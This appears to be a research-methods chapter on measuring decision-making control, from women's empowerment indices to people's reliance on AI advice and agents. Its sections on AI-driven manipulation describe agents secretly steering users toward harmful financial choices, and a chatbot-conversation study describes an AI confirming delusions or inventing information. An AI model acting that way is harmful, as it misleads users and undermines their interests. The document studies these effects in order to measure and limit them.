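Most researchers add up the answers across several matters to get an index, which they can do in more than one way. In *Measuring women's decisionmaking*, Peterman, Schwab and colleagues (2021) examined the consequences of this choice among women in cash and food transfer programmes in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen. Besides asking who decides, they asked who would have the final say after a disagreement and who would ideally have it. EMERGE, a collection of gender measures at the University of California San Diego, lists four counts that researchers can calculate from these answers.

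Two invented examples show how the counts can conflict. Rosa decides alone about food and visits, while her husband decides alone about her health care and large purchases. She would rather share all four decisions. Lena and her husband decide all four together, as she prefers, but when they disagree he gets his way on everything except food.

| Number of matters, out of four, on which she | Rosa | Lena |
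|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 2 | 0 |
| Decides alone or jointly | 2 | 4 |
| Has the final say after a disagreement | 2 | 1 |
| Has the arrangement she wants | 0 | 4 |

Rosa ranks higher on two of the counts and Lena on the other two. If a cash transfer moved many women from Rosa's position to Lena's, evaluators could report success or failure depending on which counts they used, even if everyone answered truthfully.

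With real data, too, small variations in how researchers built the index meaningfully changed how women ranked and could change the conclusion about whether a programme had a significant effect, according to the abstract of *Measuring women’s decisionmaking*. Peterman and colleagues call current practice "ad-hoc" and advise against judging a programme's effect on empowerment by standard decision questions alone. An AI index would have the same weakness if its designers chose the count after seeing the results, so they should publish their choice beforehand.

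### Deciding on all three reproductive matters

The United Nations uses a stricter rule for one of its Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030. Indicator 5.6.1 is the proportion of women aged 15 to 49 who make their own informed decisions about sexual relations, contraception and reproductive health care. It covers only women who are married or living with a partner. UNFPA's three questions are:

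- who usually makes decisions about the woman's own health care
- who usually decides whether she should use contraception
- whether she can say no to her husband or partner if she doesn't want sex

A woman passes the questions on health care and contraception if she makes those decisions alone or jointly. She passes the question on whether she can refuse sex only if she answers yes, so "depends" and "not sure" count as failures. UNFPA includes her in the final percentage only if she passes all three questions, which means a woman who passes two counts the same as one who passes none.

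The latest global figure is 56.3% for 2025, based on data from 78 countries, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The separate results are all much higher: 88.5% of women have a say over contraception, 75.4% can refuse sex, and 75% have a say over their health care.

The gap between these figures and the total comes from the all-three rule. If every woman who failed on contraception or sex also failed on health care, 75% would pass overall. If the failures overlapped as little as possible, the total would be

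88.5 + 75.4 + 75.0 − 200 = 38.9%.

If failing on one matter had nothing to do with failing on another, it would be

0.885 × 0.754 × 0.75 = 0.50, or about 50%.

If the four global figures describe the same women, the actual result is higher than 50%, so women who lack a say in one matter are somewhat more likely to lack it in another. This may be partly because some countries score badly on all three. Three separate percentages would not show whether the same women lack a say in each matter.

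Regional averages range from 36.8% in sub-Saharan Africa to 87.2% in Europe and Northern America. Central and Southern Asia is at 61.6%, Northern Africa and Western Asia at 72.4%, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia at 77.4%, and Latin America and the Caribbean at 79%. The UN's unedited text describes 61.6% and 72.4% as below the global average, although both are above that average of 56.3%. The figure for Europe and Northern America needs caution because only five of the 64 countries with complete data in UNFPA's 2024 list were in that region.

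Individual countries differ even more. In an older UNFPA brochure covering 57 countries, Ecuador ranked highest at 87%, while Mali, Niger and Senegal were below 10%. Rates also vary widely within countries. In Nigeria in 2024, 44.6% of urban women passed, compared with 17.4% of rural women, the UN Statistics Division reports. In Angola, the figure was 80.3% for women with higher education and 24.4% for those with no schooling.

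The indicator's official name refers to "informed" decisions, but none of the three questions tests whether the woman knew anything about her options. A woman whose clinic misled her about the side effects of an implant would still count as making an informed decision if she agreed to it. This omission would be more serious in a measure of control over AI-assisted decisions, because a person who acts on a chatbot's false statement about a drug also makes her own decision.

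### Asking why a person acts

The Relative Autonomy Index (RAI) scores people's reasons for acting. It comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed to explain motivation. They distinguish acting under pressure from acting on one's own values. External motivation means acting for a reward, to avoid punishment or because someone else insists. Introjected motivation means acting to please people or avoid their blame. Autonomous motivation means acting because the person enjoys the activity or thinks it worthwhile.

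EMERGE's *Relative Autonomy Index (RAI)* lists the 72 statements that Vaz and colleagues used in Chad. They cover eight activities, including paid work, housework and large purchases. For paid work, the external statements include "Because that is what other people tell me to do". An introjected one is "So that others don't think poorly of me", and an autonomous one is "Because I enjoy it". (Anyone who copies the list should check the groupings, because EMERGE's page puts most of the autonomous statements under the introjected heading.) The respondent rates each statement from 1, strongly disagree, to 4, strongly agree. Researchers average her ratings for each type of motivation and combine the three averages:

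RAI = (3 × autonomous) − (2 × external) − (1 × introjected).

The highest possible score is (3 × 4) − (2 × 1) − 1 = 9, and the lowest is (3 × 1) − (2 × 4) − 4 = −9. Because the negative weights cancel the positive one, someone who gives every statement the same rating gets 0. This is useful because some survey respondents agree with whatever the interviewer reads out.

Vaz and colleagues illustrate the scoring with Miriam, who works in a factory. Her family pushed her to take the job because they think it is a good one. She finds it dangerous and boring, and does it only for the salary and the prestige. Her ratings are 4 for external motivation, 3 for introjected and 1 for autonomous:

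(3 × 1) − (2 × 4) − (1 × 3) = −8.

A survey of who decides might have recorded that Miriam chose her own job. Her RAI shows that she did so under pressure, or at least for reasons she doesn't regard as her own. That distinction is less clear for pay. Miriam's salary is very important to her, but it lowers her autonomy score because the index treats it as an external reward. Most people who work for money would lose points in the same way.

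### The validation study in Chad

Vaz and colleagues tested the index on a 2012 national survey that included 6,232 women and 3,365 men. The theory predicts that answers will fall into three groups, but they found no more than two, with external and introjected reasons in one and autonomous reasons in the other. They therefore merged the external and introjected reasons into "controlled" motivation and simplified the formula to three times the difference between the autonomous and controlled averages. The simpler scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ones in every domain, so shorter questionnaires might work almost as well.

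The statement about acting for a reward or benefit was a problem in the data, as it was in Miriam's case. In several domains, people who agreed with it tended to agree with the autonomous statements too. Vaz and colleagues dropped it for employment, large purchases and groups. Most sets of statements were otherwise reasonably consistent, but the set about large purchases had poor consistency for both sexes.

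RAI scores correlated only weakly with the other indicators of well-being, never above 0.25, and not significantly with answers to a standard question that asks people to place their own agency on a ladder. In some domains, people with higher scores were less happy. Vaz and colleagues conclude that the index provides information that the other measures miss. That may be right, but a measure with a lot of random error would also correlate weakly with the others. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers would need to interview some respondents at length about what they meant, which Vaz and colleagues note they couldn't do.

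The study's abstract says that women had less autonomous motivation than men in all eight domains, but the results show this in six. Only women answered the questions about feeding infants, so no comparison was possible there, and making large household purchases was an exception. Among women, education had no clear relationship with the score, which is a reason not to use schooling as a stand-in for autonomy.

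Autonomy scores in different domains were only moderately related. When one of the two domains compared was housework or employment, correlations were below 0.40 for women and below 0.47 for men. A woman's autonomy in her job was therefore a poor guide to her autonomy at home, and asking about only one would have lost a good deal of information. This matters for any measure that covers health, money and work together.

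### Deciding and feeling autonomous

If asking who decides and asking why people act both measured control, people with a say in a decision should feel more autonomous about it. Seymour and Peterman tested this with data from 4,563 households in Bangladesh and 2,672 in Ghana, using a short Relative Autonomy Index (RAI) with one question for each type of motivation. They estimated how strongly deciding alone and deciding jointly were associated with felt autonomy, adjusting for age, schooling, land and other differences.

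Among Bangladeshi women, joint decisions about farming were associated with greater felt autonomy (a coefficient of 0.154, compared with 0.019 for sole decisions). For personal matters such as health, religion and daily tasks, joint decisions were associated with less felt autonomy (−0.186), and sole decisions had no clear relationship with it. Among Ghanaian women, neither joint nor sole decisions about farming predicted felt autonomy.

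A plausible explanation for the Bangladeshi results is that sharing a decision means different things in different areas of life. Men usually control farming there, so a woman with a joint say in it has gained some control, whereas one who shares decisions about her own prayers may have lost some. But fewer than 3% of the women said they decided alone on any of the farming matters except livestock, so there were few sole deciders to compare with. The difference between sole and joint decisions was also no longer statistically significant when Seymour and Peterman looked at each farming matter separately.

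In Bangladesh, 25% of women said they had no input into decisions about their own health problems, compared with 3% of men. Yet the average RAI for health was 4.13 for women and 4.03 for men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Asking who decides therefore reveals a large inequality that measuring felt autonomy does not. Seymour and Peterman accept that adaptive preferences may inflate the scores. Some women may also be content to let a trusted relative arrange their care, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

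The overall relationship was weak. Decisions and all the background characteristics together explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in felt autonomy, depending on the group, so neither kind of question can replace the other.

Seymour and Peterman also conclude that the difference between sole and joint decisions mostly disappears when spouses agree about who decides. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because it examines whether agreement changes the two coefficients by different amounts, not whether the coefficients end up equal. For Bangladeshi women's farming decisions, adding up the published estimates gives a gap between joint and sole decisions of about 0.15 when spouses disagree and about 0.12 when they agree, so most of the gap remains. In the abstract of the journal version, *Context and measurement* (2018), they claim more cautiously that the strength of the relationship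 varies with whether partners agree.

### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI), launched in 2012, combines questions about decisions and motives with information on property, time and public life. Each indicator has its own cutoff. A woman fails the workload indicator, for example, if she worked more than 10.5 hours in the previous day. Another version, pro-WEAI, is used to evaluate individual development projects. The table shows the original index and the 2019 version of pro-WEAI.

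| Index and domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| WEAI: production | Say in production decisions; autonomy in production | 1/10 |
| WEAI: resources | Owning assets; buying, selling or transferring assets; access to and decisions about credit | 1/15 |
| WEAI: income | Control over the use of income | 1/5 |
| WEAI: leadership | Group membership; speaking in public | 1/10 |
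| WEAI: time | Workload; satisfaction with leisure | 1/10 |
| Pro-WEAI: intrinsic agency | Autonomy in income; belief in one's own abilities; rejecting violence by partners; respect within the household | 1/12 |
| Pro-WEAI: instrumental agency | Say in production decisions; owning land and other assets; access to and decisions about financial services; control over income; work balance; visiting important places | 1/12 |
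| Pro-WEAI: collective agency | Group membership; membership in influential groups | 1/12 |

A woman counts as empowered under WEAI if the weights of the indicators she passes add up to at least 80%. Under pro-WEAI she needs 75%, which means nine of the twelve indicators. Both indices use a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed for measuring poverty.

These cutoffs allow more compensation than the rule for indicator 5.6.1. Suppose a farmer passes every WEAI indicator except control over the use of income. Her score is

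1 − 1/5 = 0.8,

so she counts as empowered even though she has no say over how her household spends what it earns. Someone who regards control over money as essential would have to make it a separate requirement. Under pro-WEAI, the same farmer would score 11/12, or about 92%, because its designers gave income a smaller weight. Her situation is identical, but she seems to be far more comfortably above the cutoff.

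Vaz and colleagues report that no individual or household characteristic was strongly associated with empowerment in all three pilot studies of the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index (WEAI), in Uganda, Bangladesh and Guatemala. As in Chad, education and wealth were therefore unreliable substitutes for asking people about empowerment directly. But this doesn't show that the index's cutoffs were right.

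Seymour and Peterman also cite studies from Bangladesh, Uganda and Haiti in which some respondents found the motivation questions particularly hard to understand. The designers of pro-WEAI switched to short stories about people who use their income for different reasons, and respondents say how much they resemble each person. Stories could also help in surveys about AI, since "a woman who always does what her health app suggests" is easier to picture than an abstract question about reliance.

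### Which questions work for AI

Questions about who decides can work when people know they are using AI, as Ana does with her chatbot and her savings agent. But "I decided with the chatbot" is as ambiguous as a wife's answer that she decided with her husband. It might mean that Ana weighed the chatbot's answer against her doctor's, or that she gave in to it. The question about disagreements is more informative: when the chatbot recommended one thing and she was inclined to do another, what did she do? Researchers can't interview the chatbot as they would a husband, but they can compare her answer with the saved conversation if she agrees to share it.

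Researchers could also ask people which arrangement they would prefer, because delegation that someone wants isn't in itself a loss of control. The question about refusing sex is another useful model because it concerns what a woman can do rather than what usually happens. Researchers could similarly ask a patient whether she can refuse an app's treatment plan without losing her insurance cover. She might be wrong if she has never tried, so they should also check the insurer's terms.

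The RAI applies best to people who notice the pressure they act under. A nurse might follow a hospital's software because she agrees with it, because she fears looking careless, or because her manager disciplines anyone who overrides it. Those reasons fit the index's three types well. But the index can't detect influence that a person doesn't notice, so the worker whom a career chatbot manipulated into taking a course could score 9. It also works badly for decision subjects, because a rejected applicant took no action whose reasons she could report. Chad's survey included statements that began "I am not employed", such as "Because others want me not to". None of them fits a woman who wanted a job and was rejected because software gave her a low score.

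The "who decides" questions have a more basic problem when an institution makes the decision, because an applicant may have no idea that software scored her. A wife, by contrast, usually has some idea of what her husband does in the household. Two draft questions, worded as similarly as possible, show the difference.

**Savings:** Who usually decides when money moves between your savings funds?

- I decide, without an AI program
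- I decide, after seeing an AI program's suggestion
- An AI program decides, but asks for my approval first
- An AI program decides without asking me
- Someone else
- Don't know

**Work:** Who decided whether you would get an interview for the last job you applied for?

- A person, without an AI program
- A person, after seeing an AI program's score or recommendation
- An AI program, without a person reviewing the application
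- Don't know

Ana can answer the savings question because she set up the agent and knows that it moves money without asking her. Follow-up questions can establish whether she wanted that and whether she can stop it. For the work question, she has only a rejection email. If a recruiter signed it, she may choose "a person, without an AI program", even though the recruiter never opened her file. "Don't know" helps only people who realize they don't know. Other applicants may blame software when a person read their whole application and rejected it.

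A larger sample wouldn't correct these errors, because people who share a false belief give the same wrong answer. Trends would be unreliable too. If a new law made employers tell applicants about screening software, more people would report it, and the use of AI in hiring would seem to jump when only awareness had changed.

Dividing the work question between two sources can fix it. Applicants can say whether anyone told them that software was involved, whether they received a reason, and whether they asked for a person to review the decision and what happened next. The information on what part AI played has to come from the employer's records.

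## Decisions people make with AI advice or hand to an AI agent

A person who makes a decision herself can say far more about it than a rejected job applicant can say about an employer's decision. Researchers can also record what she planned before and after she got advice, read her conversations with a chatbot, or compare an agent's transactions with her instructions. These methods can give conflicting results for the same person, and there is no accepted standard for choosing between them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, and that independent researchers have little access to real conversations.

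### Asking whether a decision felt like one's own

The Index of Autonomous Functioning is a general questionnaire that the psychologists Netta Weinstein, Andrew Przybylski and Richard Ryan published in 2012. People rate how well 15 statements describe them. Five statements concern authorship, the sense that their actions express who they are ("My decisions represent my most important values and feelings"). Another five concern curiosity about their own reactions ("I often reflect on why I react the way I do"). The last five concern pressure, and agreeing with them lowers the score ("I do things in order to avoid feeling badly about myself").

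Like the Relative Autonomy Index, this questionnaire comes from self-determination theory, but it covers how a person lives in general rather than why she does one particular thing. Ana's score therefore couldn't show whether she controls her savings. The questionnaire would be more useful for measuring change if researchers gave it to people before they started using an AI agent and again a year later, and compared their changes with those of similar people who never used one. But its statements about pressure mostly concern shame, guilt and other people's approval, so it would also miss influence that a person doesn't notice.

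Questions about a particular task can detect more of an AI system's effects on people. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 participants to oversee a delivery drone in ten short videos. Each video ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or an approaching tree, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the participant's group, simulated AI support left one, two, four or all six actions selectable and greyed out the rest. In the first nine videos, exactly one action saved the drone, and participants could always select it. At four points, participants rated two statements about autonomy from 1 to 7. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently." The other, scored in reverse, was that the limited set of actions left the participant with hardly any decisions of her own.

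Participants with only one action saved the drone most often and decided fastest, since they only had to press the one button that worked. They also felt less autonomous than every other group and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six actions did. An employer who looked only at accuracy would have judged the one-action design the best. People with two actions felt about as autonomous as those with six, so having a choice seems to have mattered more than the number of options.

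The loss took time to appear. The groups' autonomy ratings didn't differ significantly after the first video. By the fifth, people with a choice rated their autonomy 0.7 to 1 point higher than people without one, a range calculated by adding up the published estimates. A survey run on a new system's first day could easily have missed this difference.

Faas and colleagues also found that participants who had a choice and felt more autonomous made better decisions. Each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct answers. They cite this as a reason to design AI support with motivation in mind. However, participants rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than autonomy improving their decisions.

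Later work looked at AI that influences people without removing any options. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, participants got advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could always ignore it. Afterwards they rated from 0 to 6 whether they had decided on their own initiative. In one of the three tasks, the average rating was 3.1 with three advisers, compared with 3.9 with one and 4.2 with five. In the other two tasks, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Removing options had a clear effect on felt autonomy, while adding advisers had at most an inconsistent one. People still changed their answers often, so these ratings don't show that the advisers had little influence.

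### How far advice moves a decision

When the decision is a number, researchers usually measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial).

Suppose Ana plans to save $300 a month. A chatbot advises $500, and she settles on $450. Her weight of advice is

(450 − 300) ÷ (500 − 300) = 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75.

She has moved three quarters of the way from her own plan to the chatbot's figure. A score of 0 means she kept her plan, and 1 means she adopted the advice in full.

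If the chatbot had also said $300, the formula would divide by zero and researchers would have to leave the case out, even though hearing her own figure repeated might have made Ana more certain of it. Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so researchers often cap them at those limits. Ana would have scored 1.25 if she had ended up at $550, and −0.25 if she had reacted against the advice and chosen $250. When the advice is close to the person's first estimate, a small change can produce an extreme score. If the chatbot had advised $310 and Ana had chosen $340 for some unrelated reason, she would have scored 4.

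A more practical problem is that the formula for weight of advice needs an initial figure. Experimenters get one by having people answer, see the advice and then answer again, a procedure they call the judge-advisor system. Many people who ask a chatbot how much to save have no figure in mind, so their weight of advice can't be calculated, even if the chatbot determined the entire decision. Making them commit to a figure beforehand would allow the calculation but might also make them more reluctant to change their answer.

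Ana's score of 0.75 would be the same whether the chatbot helped her do what she already wanted or misled her, so it doesn't mean that she lost three quarters of her control. The chatbot may have reminded her that her employer matches whatever she saves up to $450 a month, which she had forgotten. Or the chatbot may be run by a fund company that earns a fee on every dollar she saves and exaggerated how much she will need in old age. A low score doesn't show that someone is in control either. An investor who ignores a correct warning that a scheme is fraudulent has a weight of advice of 0 and loses savings he wanted to keep.

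### Telling good advice from bad

To distinguish these cases, researchers score what people do with correct advice separately from what they do with wrong advice. This is simplest with yes-or-no questions, where one side must be right whenever the person and the AI disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba use two rates:

- Relative positive AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the AI was right and she was wrong at first.
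- Relative positive self-reliance is the share of cases in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Two invented people show why one rate isn't enough. Omar and Priya each disagree with an AI adviser 20 times.

| | Omar | Priya |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where the AI was right | 12 | 12 |
| Times he or she switched to the right answer | 10 | 4 |
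| Disagreements where the AI was wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Times he or she switched to the wrong answer | 0 | 6 |
| Switches as a share of all disagreements | 50% | 50% |
| Relative positive AI reliance | 83% | 33% |
| Relative positive self-reliance | 100% | 25% |

Omar and Priya each deferred to the AI's advice half the time, so a simple measure of reliance gives them the same score. But Omar deferred only when he should have, while Priya deferred to bad advice more often than to good advice.

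Adding the two rates helps check whether a person can tell good advice from bad, because only someone who can will reliably score above 1 in total. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to switch would score about 50% on each rate, or about 1 in total. Someone who switched 80% of the time regardless of the advice would also total about 1, with 80% on one rate and 20% on the other. Omar's total is 1.83 and Priya's is 0.58.

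Real participants were close to the coin-tosser. In their first study, Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people in Japan make 50 predictions each. Depending on the group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing advice, and each AI adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short explanation. For each of the nine combinations of task and number of advisers, the published averages add up to between 0.98 and 1.20, so whether people switched had little to do with whether the AI was right. These totals are rough because each is based on average rates for about 30 people.

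When the advisers agreed, people were more willing to follow them but hardly any better at judging when they should. In the income task with three advisers, when correct advice differed from a person's own answer, people accepted it 90% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 46% if they were split. When the advice was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 21% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 60% if they were split. A patient who asks three chatbots the same question should be careful about treating their agreement as proof, particularly if the chatbots were trained on much the same material.

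People in two of the tasks still made better final decisions with three advisers than with one. In the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Decisions can therefore improve even as people's resistance to error weakens, and a measure of control based only on accuracy would miss that weaker resistance.

Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants whether the AI had pressured them, and compared their answers with how often they switched. The two were significantly related in only one of the nine combinations. The groups were small enough to hide a modest relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat "I didn't feel pressured" as evidence that someone wasn't influenced.

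*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people favourable towards it, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other personal characteristics did. The finding on extra work is stronger, because the experiment could assign that work at random but could not assign attitudes.

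A reliance score partly measures how much effort it takes to disagree. Suppose a health app lets users accept a medication reminder with one tap but requires them to fill in three screens to decline it. A 95% acceptance rate would then be weak evidence of what they think of the reminders. Researchers should record how many steps it takes to accept and to decline and, where the company allows it, compare people who use the usual design with people who can decline as easily as accept.

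Some decisions, such as Ana's about her knee operation, have no correct answer to score people against, because two patients with the same knee problem may have good reasons to choose differently. Researchers can still test part of such a decision by showing a patient, with her consent, advice that contains one false statement, such as that people can run again two weeks after a knee replacement. They could then see whether she doubts it or asks her doctor, and would have to correct the error before she decided anything. This tests whether she can protect herself from bad information but not whether the operation suits her.

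### Advice with a hidden purpose

The AI errors discussed so far were unintentional, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) studied AI agents with hidden aims. In a randomized experiment, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three agents. The first was neutral and meant to help. The second had hidden instructions to steer people towards an option that was worse for them, and the third had the same instructions plus a set of psychological tactics. Participants rated their options before and after the conversation.

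In the financial decisions, about 60% of the people who talked to either manipulative agent moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to the neutral one. The difference of about 25 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of manipulation than the full 60%, because some people moved towards the harmful option even when the agent had no hidden purpose. Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics made no clear difference, which suggests that a capable chatbot doesn't need one to steer people.

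The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. Still, assessing Ana's $450 would require a similar method. Her weight of advice can't show whether the fund company slanted the figure, but researchers could give similar savers either the company's chatbot or an independent one and compare the amounts they choose. If savers who used the company's chatbot chose amounts $100 higher on average, the company would need to explain the difference.

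### Signs of lost control in real conversations

Experiments last about an hour and concern other people's incomes or imaginary purchases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain had access to the data because they work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. They looked for the risk of each of these three problems in every conversation.

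| Risk | What happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI may lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | She trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | She lets the AI make many decisions in several areas of life |

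This definition overlaps with control but isn't equivalent to it. Sharma and colleagues hold that anyone, even a prisoner with little freedom, can be empowered if she understands her situation and acts on her own values, so they don't consider what options she has. The patient whose insurer will pay for only one treatment wouldn't count as disempowered if she met both conditions. They also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself, so a driver wouldn't count as disempowered just because he can no longer navigate without GPS.

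A small AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI or a personal crisis. To protect privacy, an AI model summarized groups of similar conversations, and the researchers read the summaries.

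Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human ratings and found that more than 95% were within one severity level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating passes even if a person would have chosen "mild" or "severe". The first screening also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of a risk or of one of the four conditions. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing areas of life than as exact figures.

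Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more frequent in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% each of those about health and wellness and those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. An average over all conversations would therefore have understated the risk in areas such as health, because so many people use Claude for programming. People handed over decisions or actions most often in personal relationships, then in their careers, and to a substantial extent in money matters.

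These figures measure the potential for people to lose control, rather than actual loss. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor who controls access to drugs and knows far more than her patient. She could easily override his wishes, but whether she does depends on how she treats him. Similarly, Claude could replace the judgment of a user who asks it what to do at every step, but he may still do exactly what he would have wanted. The willing delegator described earlier would look at risk by this standard, though she has lost no control.

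To find actual losses, the researchers searched for signs such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me". They detected no cases of actual value judgment distortion. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a decision don't return to the same conversation to say so, and people who never notice a false belief have nothing to regret.

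Of these findings, the approval ratings raise the most doubt about measuring control by asking users if they are satisfied. Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false. Approval fell well below average only when users had acted against their values, and these users often said that they had.

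This pattern is consistent enough that a high satisfaction score shouldn't count towards a finding of control, though some of it could have innocent explanations. People may like being able to hand over a decision, and may be right to. A rating also covers the whole conversation, so it can't show that users liked the risky part, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that the risks became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They don't claim to know why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, and users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. New versions of Claude came out shortly before the rise, but a single release wouldn't fully explain an increase that continued over several months.

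The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately. If Ana discusses her knee with Claude on Monday and again on Friday, they see two unconnected conversations. They don't see her appointment with the surgeon in between, so they can't tell whether she followed the advice, ignored it or forgot it. The study also covers only Claude, whose users may differ from those of other chatbots. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis and collect the missing information, for instance by asking consenting users a month later what they did and whether they stand by it.

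### How much people want to hand over

An agent such as the one that manages Ana's savings may give her no advice to follow or resist. Whether she has the kind of indirect control Sen described depends partly on what she wants, so researchers have begun to ask people how much decision-making they would hand over.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant judged one from each area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

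| Area of life | Average answer | Wanted the AI to do everything |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Workplace and professional support | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

On average, people are about equally willing to hand over decisions about money, work and physical health, but they are more sharply divided about money. About 17% of answers about personal finance favoured handing over everything, while 18.7% favoured handing over nothing, so a savings agent that suited the average person would suit neither group. The averages also depend on which five scenarios represent each area. For example, people may readily let an agent book a check-up but not interpret their symptoms.

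Trust was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted to delegate to AI. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other differences, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted to delegate about half a point more. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for a task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no separate difference. These results don't show that the trust was justified, because people who trust an unreliable agent would also delegate more to it.

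Wheeler and colleagues argue that "how much should the AI do?" combines several questions. They separate execution (how much of the work the AI does), collaboration (how far the person stays involved), leadership (who directs the work) and authority (who can approve or overrule). One participant wanted an agent to coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. This preference would score high on execution and low on giving up authority, and a single scale can't show both.

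They call this wish "bounded autonomy" and say that participants often expressed it, but their own counts give weaker support than "often" suggests. Only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, whereas 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or take some action. However, the question was about how people wanted the AI to do the task, and many may have taken their right to overrule it for granted. Asking directly about approval would settle the point.

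In an earlier study that covered paid work in more detail, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) audited 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. They used a five-level scale, from tasks an AI does alone to tasks that depend on a person throughout. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary.

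That gap could mean workers underestimate AI, or that they value their part in the work for reasons other than the result. It doesn't show that they have less control than they want, because Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes with experts' views, not with what happens in their workplaces. An accountant may want an equal partnership with AI on a task that her employer has already given entirely to an agent. People's preferences have less effect at work than at home because the employer usually decides what to delegate.

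Both studies have limitations. Workers in 2025 were judging agents much less capable than those available at the end of 2026. In Wheeler and colleagues' sample, 62% had a positive view of AI and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the general public may well want to hand over less to agents. Their participants were also imagining agents rather than using them, and could change their minds after one expensive mistake.

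### Comparing preferred and actual control

Preferences become useful for measuring control when researchers set them beside what an agent really does. Say Ana wants to approve every transfer above $1,000. Over a year, her agent's log contains 12 such transfers, and the agent asked her first in nine cases. She got the control she wanted in

9 ÷ 12 = 75%

of them. The other three are failures even if they made money, because she had reserved those decisions for herself.

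If Ana approved eight of the nine requests within two seconds of the notification, she can't have read those eight. A log would show nine decisions under her authority, though she may have thought about only one. A quick approval can still be sound if she recognizes a regular monthly transfer at a glance, so researchers should ask her about a few of these approvals soon afterwards.

They could also test whether she would step in when something went wrong. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organization periodically tests whether its employees depend too much on AI. The company could run a simple version for savers. Ana would agree to the drill months in advance, and the company would later notify her of a fictitious transfer that broke her own limits and record whether she objected before the deadline. If she did, she has kept control in the sense that she is ready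 to intervene. If she didn't, her right to stop the agent is of little practical use to her, at least on that day.

Because people's preferences can adapt to the control they have, researchers should publish both preferred and actual control, not only the difference between them. If the agent stopped asking Ana for approval and she got used to it, the difference would fall to zero even though she had less control than before.

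The opposite mismatch, in which people have more control than they asked for, is also worth recording. Some people want to hand over a decision completely, but the agent interrupts them ten times a day, and they may start approving everything without looking. A measure that gave points for every approval request would rate this agent above one that asked only when its owner wanted it to.

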